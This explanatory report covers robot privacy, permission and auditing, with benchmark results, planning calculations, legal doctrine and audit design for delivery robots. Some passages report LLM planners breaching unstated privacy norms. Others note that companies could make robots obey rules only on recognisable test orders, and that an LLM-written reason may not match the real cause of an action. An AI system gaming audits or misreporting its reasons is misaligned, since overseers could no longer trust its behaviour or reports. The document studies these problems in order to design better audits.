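The European Data Protection Board says that keeping ordinary surveillance video for a few days is often enough, because owners usually notice damage within a day or two. A delivery company should notice a damaged robot at least as quickly, so it would need a good reason to keep a month of uneventful video. A passer-by might take longer to make an injury claim, but that justifies saving only the video of the collision.

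### Staff who see inside the home

A robot's camera can let the company's staff watch people even if nobody saves the video. Remote workers supervise many delivery robots and take over when one gets stuck. The Serve employee who emailed the police in March 2023 was the robot's remote driver.

A robot's cameras are more intrusive in a home. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its NEO household robot in October 2025, it said staff could guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned, seeing the home through its cameras. It said owners would have to approve these sessions, and could blur people and put rooms off limits. Those controls are useful, but an owner can approve a session without a visiting friend or a cleaner knowing that a stranger may be watching.

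Contractors can also pass images on. In 2020, workers in Venezuela who were labelling pictures from iRobot's test vacuum cleaners posted some of them in online groups, including one of a woman on a toilet. iRobot said the people in those homes had agreed to share data for development, but they had presumably not agreed to have it posted online. A promise about how images will be used works only if everyone who handles them keeps it, but a physical camera cover would have prevented the picture from being taken.

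### Information and its setting

The theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains why agreeing to one use of an image does not mean agreeing to others. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) summarises the theory as treating privacy as the flow of information in ways that suit its social context, not simply as secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

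When a family eats dinner at a lit window, the ordinary norms of a street allow a passer-by to glance in and walk on. If a robot company stores the scene and sells it to a furniture shop, the same information goes to a different recipient on different terms. The theory can therefore explain what is wrong with the sale even though anyone passing could see the dinner. It also distinguishes a report of an attempted theft from a request for video of everyone who attended a protest.

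The theory is harder to apply where people have no settled expectations, as with many robots. A company could also film people until they came to expect it, then cite that expectation as the norm. The EDPB guidelines similarly warn that unnecessary surveillance could lead people to accept a lack of privacy as normal.

### Privacy tests for robot planners

Shen and colleagues built the EAPrivacy benchmark to see whether language models recognise such norms when they control a robot. It has more than 400 scenarios in over 60 settings, such as homes, offices and labs. They tested 16 models or model versions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four kinds of task.

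The simplest task was to list the sensitive objects on a piece of furniture, such as a passport on a desk among 3 to 30 ordinary things. On average, models found the sensitive object 63.9% of the time with three other objects and 52% with thirty. They also listed many objects that weren't sensitive. The word "sensitive" may have caused part of the difficulty, because 14 of the 16 models tended to interpret it as dangerous or fragile, and so listed knives and glasses.

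Another task tested whether models changed their behaviour with the situation. For example, a robot can clean an empty room but shouldn't start cleaning during a private meeting. Models chose among three actions that people had rated as appropriate, neutral and inappropriate. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the appropriate action 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a case close to the problem of recording, some models rated it as neutral for a robot to continue its patrol past a private conversation in a hospital corridor.

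The worst results came when a job conflicted with an unstated wish for privacy. In one scenario, the robot perceives someone hiding a surprise gift, then is told to move everything. Models' plans disturbed or revealed the private object in 71% to 98% of trials. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 86%, which doesn't match its results.) GPT-5 with high reasoning did so in 78% of trials, but always chose correctly when given three possible actions. The multiple-choice test was easier, since two of the three actions left the object alone, but the gap suggests that the model could recognise the norm without applying it in a plan.

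Models did much better when safety had to override privacy, such as when a robot hears a cry for help from a neighbour's flat. The model versions in the main results chose the right one of two actions in 95% to 100% of these cases.

These scores are only a rough guide to how a current robot would behave. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they worked from structured scene descriptions instead of camera images. Five researchers supplied the human ratings, based on US norms. Newer tests have still produced similar results. In the 2026 NormAct test, models rarely stayed out of someone else's bedroom until they got a reminder. But staying out of a bedroom and leaving a gift alone only concern where a robot goes and what it touches, and a robot could do both while sending video of the whole house to a server.

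### What the robot can do and what the company must do

Good behaviour by the robot therefore covers only some of the duties.

| Duty | The robot's part | The company's part |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid filming private rooms | Limit zoom and mask windows | Never instruct it to look inside |
| Tell people about the camera | Carry a sign | Publish the full details and answer questions |
| Keep footage briefly | Overwrite its own memory | Delete copies on servers and with contractors |
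| Use footage only for its stated purpose | Send as little as possible | Control access, sales and AI training |
| Limit disclosure to the police | None, once it has sent the video | Check each request and its legal basis |
| Answer requests for copies or deletion | Delete video it still holds | Find the footage and blur other people |

The company's duties are harder for outsiders to check, because doing so would require access to its data logs as well as observation of the robot. These duties also grow with the amount of video the company keeps. If a pedestrian asks for a copy, the company has to find that person in its recordings, which may mean collecting more information about them. A company that deletes its video after two days can tell anyone who asks later that it no longer has any. Serve's notice describes extra identity checks for requests involving robot data, but it excludes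 information collected in public spaces from the state privacy rights it lists.

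## What to do when permission is unclear or rules conflict

Every approach to local rules leaves some doubt. A record of permissions can be out of date, a model can misread a by-law, and a camera cannot show whether the person waving from the gate owns the garden. When a robot cannot tell whether it may enter a place, record there or touch something, its designers can have it follow the strictest rule known anywhere, follow its best estimate of the local rule, ask a person, or withdraw.

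### Who pays for each mistake

| Policy | Typical mistake | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule anywhere | Obeying a ban that doesn't apply here | Customers, who wait longer or go unserved |
| Best local estimate | Entering, recording or taking without permission | The householder, passer-by or owner, and the operator if anyone complains |
| Ask a person | Interrupting someone needlessly, or believing someone with no authority | The person asked, or the real owner |
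| Withdraw | Leaving when the robot was welcome | The customer, and the operator through lost business |

Following the strictest rule works when it barely limits what the robot can do. A robot could keep its microphone off in every state and still deliver most parcels. But Toronto bans delivery robots from pavements, so a robot that applied the strictest pavement rule everywhere could not use pavements at all. Some rules differ without either being stricter, such as driving on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston.

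If the robot acts on its best estimate of what is allowed, its mistakes mainly affect people who gain nothing from the delivery. There could be many such mistakes, because AI models still often get local rules wrong.

Asking helps only if the robot asks the right person. A remote supervisor can check an order or phone the customer, but cannot give permission to cross a neighbour's lawn. German law already gives self-driving vehicles a human supervisor to ask. *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), by Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, describes this role as "technical supervision". The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly, but the vehicle must alert them when it needs someone to approve a manoeuvre or switch off the self-driving function.

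The same law requires a form of withdrawal. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic rules must switch by itself to a condition that minimises risk, according to TU Braunschweig (2023), a German technical university. Although withdrawing looks like the safe choice for a delivery robot, it could leave the same customers unserved every time, such as people who live in flats with a shared entrance or in houses whose paths are missing from the map.

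### When entry is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how sure a robot should be before it enters. Suppose permitted entry is worth 1, trespass costs 9, and the robot puts the probability that it has permission at p. On average, entering is worth:

```
p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9
```

Entering without asking has a positive expected value only when p, the probability that the robot has permission, is above 0.9. Withdrawing has a value of 0. If asking reduces the value by 0.1 and always gets a true answer, the robot enters only when it has permission, so the expected value of asking is p − 0.1.

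| Probability of permission | Enter | Withdraw | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.89 |

With these numbers, asking is the best policy when the probability that the robot has permission is between 0.1 and almost 0.99. Asking is worth less if people give wrong answers. Suppose the probability is 0.8 and, when the robot doesn't have permission, half of the people it asks still say yes. Asking is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 9, or −0.2, and the robot would do better to leave. If the answers are reliable but half the time nobody is there to answer, asking is still worth 0.3.

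The result also depends on whose costs the operator counts. If only one trespass in ten leads to a complaint, and the operator ignores the rest, trespass costs it 0.9 on average instead of 9. Its robots would then enter whenever the probability of permission was above 47%. A regulator that wants robots to be 90% sure of permission before entering would have to make trespasses easier to detect or more expensive.

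Counting withdrawal as 0 also assumes that a failed delivery harms nobody. If the parcel contains medicine and withdrawal counts as −2, entry beats withdrawal above a probability of 0.7. That threshold is reasonable when the doubt is about the customer's own gate, but harder to defend when the robot would cross a neighbour's garden, because the neighbour would bear more risk for someone else's benefit.

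The calculation is suitable when a robot is unsure whether it has permission, but not for overriding a refusal. Many people in Rule's poll would have refused drone flights over their homes at any price, so no finite cost of trespass can represent their view.

Other acts need different numbers. Throwing away a guest's coat is hard to undo, while leaving it on the sofa does almost no harm. A household robot might therefore treat wrongly throwing it away as 99 times as bad as wrongly leaving it, and require 99% confidence that nobody wants the coat before discarding it.

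### Putting a price on broken norms

A robot may also know two rules perfectly well and be unable to obey both. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, deal with this by letting a robot suspend a norm temporarily, at a cost. They tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner with up to four norms, each with a weight:

- keep the rooms clean (1);
- don't talk to people while they are speaking (5);
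- avoid damage to itself (200);
- don't injure people or allow them to come to harm (40,000).

At each time step, the robot chooses an action and decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight. Given the probability of each action's outcomes, the planner searches for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty. Penalties count for 1% less at each step than at the one before, so suspending a norm of weight 1 forever gives a total penalty of 100 instead of an infinite one.

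With cleaning as its only norm, the robot occasionally stopped to recharge, because a flat battery would have ended its cleaning for good. When it came to a puddle that could damage it, it waited for the water to evaporate. Waiting carried a penalty of 2.97, compared with 200 for vacuuming up the water.

Broken glass was more serious because it could also injure a person who walked in. Ignoring the glass for a single step had an expected penalty of at least 5,001, so the robot vacuumed it up despite the damage. In the last scenario, the robot could warn the person, who was on the phone in another room. It interrupted the call to do so and then left the glass on the floor permanently, for a penalty of 103.96.

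These choices are sensible, except perhaps leaving the glass on the floor, which depends heavily on the settings. If each step counted for 0.5% less than the one before instead of 1%, the total penalty for leaving the glass would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum it up. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less at all.

The method also becomes slow as the number of norms grows. Each new norm doubles the number of keep-or-suspend combinations for every action, so 20 norms would produce more than a million. Someone also has to choose the weights, although Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* presents a way to infer them from observed behaviour. But a robot that learned from couriers who cut across lawns when they were late would give a low weight to the norm against crossing lawns.

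### Keeping up with one person's wishes

Sometimes the conflicting rules come from one person who has changed her mind. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, give the example of Karli, who says "Do not share my medical records" and later allows the software to tell her husband about her prescriptions. Their method compares how broad each statement is and when she made it:

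- A later permission makes an exception to a broader ban.
- A later ban cancels any permission that it fully covers.
- A ban that is narrower than a permission makes an exception to it, whichever came first.
- If a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban wins where they do.

The designer also chooses whether an act is forbidden (a "prohibitive" default) or allowed (a "permissive" default) when the person has said nothing. Olson and colleagues recommend a prohibitive default for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and a permissive one for simple acts, such as walking. A delivery robot would need a prohibitive default for private gardens, since walking there is not a simple act, except where custom permits it to approach the door.

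The researchers proved that their rules never make the same act both permitted and forbidden. They also tested a chatbot on 1,536 artificial dialogues about people's likes and dislikes, and it gave the right response every time. Because the researchers decided which responses were right, the test is good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly, but not that people would agree with the rules. For instance, a householder who allows deliveries to the back door and later tells a stray robot "no robots in my garden" may not mean to cancel her own deliveries.

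A more serious limit for robots is that the method follows only one person's norms at a time.

### A customer's instruction and a "no entry" sign

Suppose a customer asks for a parcel to be delivered to the back door, but the side gate has a "no entry" sign. If the customer put up the sign, the method that Olson and colleagues propose sensibly lets the robot use the path to the back door, because the request is later and narrower than the sign. The robot still may not wander round the garden.

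If a landlord put up the sign, the robot first has to find out who may admit visitors. A tenant's consent may be enough under Virginia's drone bill, but another state or a lease might require the landlord's consent.

Weights are a poor substitute for that information. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each time step a parcel is undelivered and 9 for a one-step trespass. Leaving the parcel undelivered for ten steps would bring a total penalty of about 9.6. A robot using Kasenberg and Scheutz's method would therefore ignore the sign and deliver the parcel, but only because the delay would last longer than the trespass.

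The robot should ask the customer to come to the gate or choose another place for the parcel. If she doesn't answer, it should leave. She then has to deal with the failed delivery, but she is better placed than the robot to settle the matter with her landlord.

### A city boundary in the middle of a delivery

Neighbouring cities' rules usually don't conflict, because each applies only within its own city, but a robot may cross from one city to the other during a delivery. Suppose a restaurant is in a city that allows pavement robots, and the customer lives three streets inside a city that bans them. A route planner that penalises banned streets rather than excluding them might still send the robot down those three. The operator should check the whole route, including the way back, before accepting the order.

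If the problem appears only during the trip, for example because a street has just closed to robots, the robot should stop before entering the restricted area and ask its supervisor. The customer could collect the meal there, or a person could carry it the rest of the way. If neither is possible, the robot should go back and the operator should refund the customer, because the operator accepted the order.

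Where two neighbouring cities allow robots but set different speed limits, the stricter limit is a good default near the boundary, because the robot's estimate of its position may be slightly wrong. Slowing from 10 miles an hour to 3 for the last 20 metres adds about ten seconds.

### Entry to help an injured person

In the hardest case, a delivery robot's camera shows someone lying on the ground behind a closed garden gate. The legal doctrine of necessity allows some otherwise unlawful acts when they are needed to prevent a more serious harm. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a classic example from the Supreme Court of Vermont, a family caught in a storm on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock. The owner's servant untied it, and the storm drove the boat ashore, destroying it and injuring the family. The court held that necessity could justify using the dock, and that the family could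 sue. It wrote that the doctrine "applies with special force to the preservation of human life".

*Ploof* also mentions that a traveller who finds a road suddenly and temporarily blocked may cross the land beside it without trespassing. A delivery company would have a weak claim to necessity if its robot crossed neighbouring land to get around a skip on the pavement when it could easily have waited or turned back.

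In *Case v. Montana* (2026), police entered a man's home without a warrant because they feared he had shot himself. The U.S. Supreme Court held that officers may do this if they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that an occupant is seriously injured or about to be. They may not search further than the emergency requires.

In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch traced this power to a much older privilege that private citizens also have. They may enter someone's land if this is, or reasonably appears at the time to be, necessary to prevent serious harm to a person, even if they turn out to be wrong. They lose the privilege if they know, or have reason to know, that the person they want to help is unwilling, and they may not act in a way that a reasonable person would consider unnecessary.

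It is unsettled whether this privilege would cover a robot's operator. *Machines Without Principals*, an article on liability for AI, describes today's machines as agents or instruments of people and companies that the law can hold responsible, though it suggests fully autonomous machines may be different. If an operator is liable for trespass because it used a machine to enter, it should also be able to rely on the defences to trespass. This argument is strongest when a remote supervisor looks at the video and sends the robot in, because a person has judged that help was necessary.

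If the software acts alone, a court would have to decide whose judgment to assess. It could ask whether the company acted reasonably in programming that response for that kind of situation. However, some criminal courts have treated necessity as an excuse for people whose will gives way under extreme pressure, and a programmer working months in advance doesn't face that pressure. The defence fits software better where necessity makes the act itself lawful.

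Someone with a successful defence to trespass might still have to pay for the damage. In American law, a person who breaks a fence to save a third person generally has to pay for the fence, even though the entry was lawful.

The two research methods give opposite answers here. With weights like the vacuum cleaner's, preventing an injury easily outweighs avoiding trespass. But under Olson's rules, a ban wins when it only partly overlaps with a permission, so a householder's "no robots in my garden" would override a general permission to enter in emergencies. Designers would need to rank the emergency rule above the householder's ban, which a formal logic with priorities allows.

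Giving a large weight to preventing injury also causes false alarms. If preventing a serious injury is worth 1,000 points and trespass still carries a penalty of 9, the robot should enter whenever the chance of an injury is above 0.9%. A robot that entered at that threshold would go into about 110 gardens for every person it helped, and would disturb many people who were in no danger. The law requires a stronger justification for entry than a 1% chance of injury.

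Entry must also be necessary, and most delivery robots could do little for an injured person once inside the property. In *Case v. Montana*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor suggested that police responding to a mental health crisis should sometimes try speaking from a distance or phoning first. A robot can do both from the pavement, so it should call out through its speaker, alert its supervisor and contact the emergency services. It should enter only if it can give help that cannot wait, such as bringing a defibrillator.

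## How compliance could be audited

Suppose a householder complains that a delivery robot drove across her lawn on Tuesday, and the company replies that the robot stayed on the path. To settle the dispute, an auditor would have to find out which rule applied at that address that day, what the robot perceived, what was actually there, and what the robot did.

An auditor needs all four because a robot can go wrong in several ways. If it was using last year's by-law, the fault is in its rules. If it had the right rule but took the lawn for pavement, the fault is in its perception. If it recognised the lawn and crossed it anyway, the auditor should look at the planner and at the penalty the company set for trespass. The true position has to come from outside the robot, because a robot that mistakes a lawn for pavement will log that it was on the pavement.

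### Decision logs and the ethical black box

A decision log is usually the only direct evidence of which rule a robot applied and what information it relied on. The software that Waldner and colleagues tested logs the rule and facts behind every verdict. But more than half of its alarms about the forbidden cell were false, and the entries for those alarms accurately recorded the wrong information that the software had used.

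*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard recorder for robots that interact with people, modelled on aircraft flight data recorders. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, movement commands and decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) adds that the recorder should sample the positions of the robot's joints, so that investigators can work out its pose. Knowing the pose would help in a dispute over whether a household robot picked up a guest's coat.

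The main purpose of an audit is to investigate accidents and near misses. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a record of the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would show an investigator exactly why it made the wrong decision. It also suggests writing a robot's ethics in a standard machine-readable language, which regulators could use to certify robots.

The 2022 draft requires much less. Each operating record must contain the time and a checksum, but camera frames, sound, and the robot's decision and reason are optional. The draft has no standard field for the robot's location or the rule it applied, although manufacturers can add their own fields. A recorder could therefore meet the draft standard and be almost useless in a trespass dispute.

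When the recorder is full, it overwrites the oldest records. This is reasonable for accidents, which people usually report quickly, but a householder who comes home from holiday to find wheel marks may ask for the record after it has been overwritten. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it protects only against accidental damage to the data. Someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

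### Drones' broadcast identification

Drones in the United States generally have to broadcast Remote ID, a kind of digital licence plate. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA, explains that the signal includes an identifier, the time, and the drone's position, altitude and speed. It also gives the location of the control station or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA and the police or security staff it authorises can match the identifier to an owner.

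Remote ID receivers provide evidence that does not depend on the drone operator's own account. ASSURE's researchers analysed more than 5,000 flights, some above the 400-foot limit, using data from receivers that the detection company Pierce Aerospace ran near airports and other busy sites. The receivers also captured the path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis. However, receivers have a range of about 10 miles at most, and no single network collects their data. In April 2025 only half of the drones registered for non-recreational use had Remote ID, though the share has probably risen since.

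Remote ID is also too imprecise for most disputes over gardens. FAA rules require the broadcast position to be within 100 feet of the true one, and the altitude within 150 feet, 95% of the time. A drone that seems to be over a 40-foot-wide garden may be two gardens away. An auditor could not reliably apply a 200-foot limit using an altitude that might be wrong by 150 feet.

The signal also does not show whether a flight had permission. ASSURE's team compared the flights it detected with approvals from the FAA's automated system for flights near airports, and the two did not match. Some of the unmatched flights may have been illegal, but many may have had another kind of authorisation.

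Local police have been slow to use the Remote ID signal. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the state, local and tribal forces it contacted knew little about it. The FAA has since built a tool that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration, and at a conference in March 2026 the agency demonstrated how police could get Remote ID information. The FAA expects its forthcoming Part 108 rule to settle how drones could also share their location over a network in real time.

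### Trip data shared with cities

Pavement robots have no equivalent broadcast, but cities can require companies to share trip data. Many already do this for rental scooters through the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a common format for sharing data between cities and transport companies. According to POLIS's *Open Mobility Foundation launches MDS 2.0*, the second version added delivery robots and improved the tools cities use to publish their rules digitally.

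The Mobility Data Specification's *Delivery Robots* page lists what a company can report. Each trip has a type, such as delivery, return, advertising or mapping, and a label for whether a person, software or both drove the robot. The robot's status changes when it drops off an order, loses contact or crosses a city boundary. A city could use this data to enforce a cap on fleet size, or to find robots that roam the pavements without making deliveries.

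None of the fields records whether the robot had permission, what it perceived or which rule it applied. A company can report how many cameras a robot has, but not whether they were saving video. The location data is also weak evidence of trespass. One participant in *Trip data for delivery robots*, an online discussion about the standard, put the error in satellite positioning at 5 to 50 metres, depending on the device and operator. Even a 5-metre error can make a robot on the pavement appear to be on a lawn.

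### Complaints and staged visits

People affected by a robot can complain only if they are at home, notice it and know whom to contact. Many incidents may therefore go unreported, as seems to have happened with driverless cars. A California Assembly analysis, which drew on emergency calls and social media posts in San Francisco, concluded that the reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total. Companies' own reports can also have gaps. The Frisc, a local news site, reported that the driverless taxi company Waymo had filed no report with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about a six-car pile-up involving one of its cars.

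Auditors also need to compare raw counts with how much the robots operate. According to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026), Waymo got 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, or about 11 a day in 2025 and 21 a day in 2026. But Waymo was carrying far more passengers, so the figures do not show whether a typical trip became more likely to break parking rules. Complaints are least useful for auditing recording, because a passer-by cannot see whether a camera is saving what it films.

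In a staged visit, the auditor orders a delivery to an address where she has set the permissions herself, so she knows what the robot should do. Staged visits are expensive and can miss rare situations, and companies may learn to spot them. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Similarly, if every test order came from a new account, a delivery company could make its robots follow the rules only on orders from new accounts.

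| Evidence | Which rule applied | What the robot perceived | What it did | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decision log | The rule it used, right or wrong | Yes | What it tried to do | No |
| Black box, 2022 draft | Only if the maker adds it | Optional | Optional | No |
| Remote ID | No | No | Rough position | No |
| MDS trip data | No | No | Rough route | No |
| Complaint | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
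| Staged visit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

A staged visit combined with a full decision log covers all four questions, so a good audit needs both.

### An audit of a delivery fleet

A company with robots in 50 cities might claim that its robots break a local rule on entry in fewer than one in 1,000 of the visits where they could break one. An auditor could test the claim as follows.

1. **Write down the rules.** For each city, a lawyer lists the rules that apply, with their sources and effective dates. She also specifies what counts as a breach, such as any wheel on the grass, so that nobody can choose a convenient interpretation afterwards.
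2. **Fix the software.** The company identifies the version it wants the auditor to test. The result applies only to that version, and a major update means new tests.
3. **Choose the places.** The company gives the auditor a confidential list of the places it used for training, testing and mapping. She draws some addresses at random from its ordinary service area and others from towns that are not on the list. She also invents house rules, such as "side gate only on weekdays", which cannot have been in the training data.
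4. **Set up the situations.** Some visits are ordinary. In others, the shortest route crosses a neighbour's lawn, a landlord's sign contradicts the customer's instructions, or the customer withdraws permission when the robot is halfway up the path. To test recording, two actors have a private conversation beside the robot and use a made-up phrase. If the robot can pick things up, the auditor leaves someone else's parcel beside the one it should collect.
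5. **Measure the truth separately.** Surveyors mark the property boundaries, and fixed cameras film the robot's wheels. Everyone taking part, including the neighbours, agrees beforehand, but neither the company nor the robot knows about these agreements.
6. **Collect the logs.** The company hands over the robot's log before it learns the result. The auditor compares the log with her own record and classifies each error as a wrong rule, a wrong perception or a wrong action. She also searches the company's servers for the made-up phrase.
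7. **Count refusals as well as breaches.** A robot that never leaves the depot breaks no rules. The auditor therefore reports how often robots turned back when they were welcome.
8. **Publish the results.** The report gives the number of visits and breaches for each rule and city, and separate figures for the unfamiliar towns.

The search in step 6 covers only the systems the auditor can access. If the company sends audio to a contractor, the auditor needs to search the contractor's systems too, and finding nothing does not prove that nobody kept a copy.

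### How many visits are enough

If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent visits is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

After 3,000 visits without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1 in 1,000 visits. To establish the same bound separately in each of 50 cities, the auditor would need 50 × 3,000 = 150,000 visits. At $50 a visit, the cost would rise from $150,000 to $7.5 million.

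Even 150,000 visits would not give 95% confidence in all 50 cities at once. If every city had a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, each would still have a 5% chance of a clean result, so two or three would probably pass by luck. About 6,900 visits per city, or 345,000 in total, would keep the chance of any city passing by luck below 5%.

Requiring a perfect score can also fail companies whose fleets are within the limit. A fleet with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 visits without a violation. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 58,500. The auditor could allow one violation and raise the number of visits to about 4,740, which gives the same upper bound. The fleet with a rate of 1 in 2,000 would then pass 32% of the time.

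These figures all assume that the visits are independent, but robots with the same software tend to repeat the same mistake. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026) reports an example. If an auditor visits each of 100 addresses 30 times, and the robot always behaves the same way at a given address, she has 100 independent checks instead of 3,000, and the upper bound is about 3%. Visiting 3,000 different addresses once each would be better.

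### When to combine results from different cities

Pooling results from all cities can hide a high violation rate in one of them. Suppose an auditor makes 60 visits in each of 50 cities. The robots never break the rule in 49 cities, but they break it on 2% of visits in the last. There is a 30% chance that the auditor sees no violations. The fleet's average rate of 0.04% is below the 0.1% limit, even though the rate in the last city is 20 times the limit.

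An auditor can reasonably pool results from different cities when the robots have the same hardware and software, the rule is the same in substance, and the auditor has chosen comparable sites at random. Staying off a marked lawn, for example, is much the same task in Phoenix as in Denver. If errors depend mainly on snow or overgrown hedges, the auditor should group the results by those conditions rather than by city.

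Pooling results across cities is not justified when testing whether the robot has the right local rule. But if the company stores its rules in a file, the auditor can have every rule checked instead of sampling. With 20 rules in each of 50 cities, a team of lawyers could check all 1,000 entries. The auditor can then pool the visits that test whether the robot follows a correctly stored rule. If a model instead reads the law afresh on each trip, there is no fixed file to check, and the case for testing each city separately is much stronger.

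An audit should report a separate result for unfamiliar towns. If 1,000 of the 3,000 visits take place there and all are clean, the upper bound for those towns is about 1 in 333. A company that wants to claim 1 in 1,000 for places it has never mapped would need 3,000 clean visits in such places.

### Privacy and the company's interest in the log

A log detailed enough to settle a trespass dispute also shows who ordered what, when they were at home and perhaps who answered the door. In the MDS discussion, participants pointed out that most deliveries end at homes or businesses, so trip data might reveal customers' habits or a company's trade secrets. One participant suggested rounding the coordinates, but another replied that satellite positioning was already too imprecise for rounding to add much privacy. The group left the standard unchanged because cities can already choose not to collect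 some fields.

Staged visits avoid much of this conflict because everyone taking part has agreed, so the auditor can keep full video and sensor data. For ordinary trips, the city may need only counts by street and hour. The robot could keep its detailed log for a few days and preserve the relevant minutes if someone complains. It could also store conclusions, such as "gate closed", instead of images, but then nobody could check whether the gate was closed.

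A company that expects lawsuits over its robots has a reason to leave optional log fields empty or delete data quickly, because a detailed log can prove a true complaint as well as disprove a false one. If a language model supplies the reason for a robot's decision, that explanation may not be what actually caused the robot to act.

The city should therefore specify in the permit which fields a robot must record, and for how long. The company could also send the city a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the trips, but it would no longer match the log if the log were changed later. The city could not use it to detect a log that was false from the start, which is another reason to compare logs with staged visits. If a required log is missing, the regulator could presume the complaint is correct unless the company proves otherwise.

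### Intent and insurance

A householder's case against a robot's operator depends partly on intent. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, treats entry as trespass if someone intends to enter the land or to send a thing there. They need not intend to break a rule, and an honest mistake about permission or boundaries is generally no defence. The owner need not prove any damage. So a company would probably be liable if its planner sent a robot across a lawn because of a map error.

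If a robot enters land by accident, for example by sliding on ice, the operator is normally liable only if it was careless and the robot caused harm. A positioning error is harder to classify, because the operator meant the robot to move but not to enter that land. If the software estimates a 60% chance that entry is permitted and the robot goes in, the entry is deliberate, even though no person chose that lawn. A court would probably treat this as the operator's intentional act, since the operator designed or chose software that takes such risks.

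Criminal trespass usually requires more than entering without permission, such as knowing that one has no permission. A log showing that the software estimated a 10% chance of permission might help a prosecutor, but proving what anyone at the company knew would be hard.

Several states require insurance for personal delivery devices. Florida, for example, requires at least $100,000 of liability cover for the combined operations of an operator's robots. A company with 1,000 robots could meet that minimum with an average of $100 of cover per robot. The full $100,000 might not pay for one serious injury, though large companies usually buy more. Insurance is also a poor remedy for trespass without damage, because standard business policies mainly cover injury and property damage, and an owner whose lawn is unharmed may win only a token sum.

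### California's notices to driverless-car companies

Traffic law has a similar problem when there is no driver to fine. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo but could only contact the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025). California's AB 1777 lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reported that these notices began on 1 July 2026.

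Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, an officer who observes an alleged traffic violation can issue a notice with the date, time, place and number plate. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, unless the DMV sets a different deadline. A notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it.

Piedmont Exedra points out that the law sets no specific punishment. The California DMV can use the notices when it decides on permits and tracks safety. It has also proposed that companies report the notices, among other measures, instead of "disengagements", the occasions when a test vehicle's self-driving system stops driving.

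It is too early to say whether the notices have improved driving, and there seems to be no public count of them. Problems continued. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how several Waymos got into difficulty near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July, when at least one that was carrying two passengers drove over an exploding firework. San Francisco's mayor then asked the state for new standards (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). In September, San Diego's council also called for more safeguards (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

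The state has since adopted stronger measures. From 2028, a new law, SB 1246, will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when driverless cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). It is unclear whether any notices contributed to that decision. After the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station, San Diego transport officials asked for greater local control (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

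The notices cover only the Vehicle Code and local traffic ordinances, so an officer could not use one for trespass, recording or taking property. A city could create a similar notice for pavement robots that covers entry to gardens as well as traffic offences. It should publish the notices with each company's number of trips, to make companies easier to compare.

### Liability afterwards or checks beforehand

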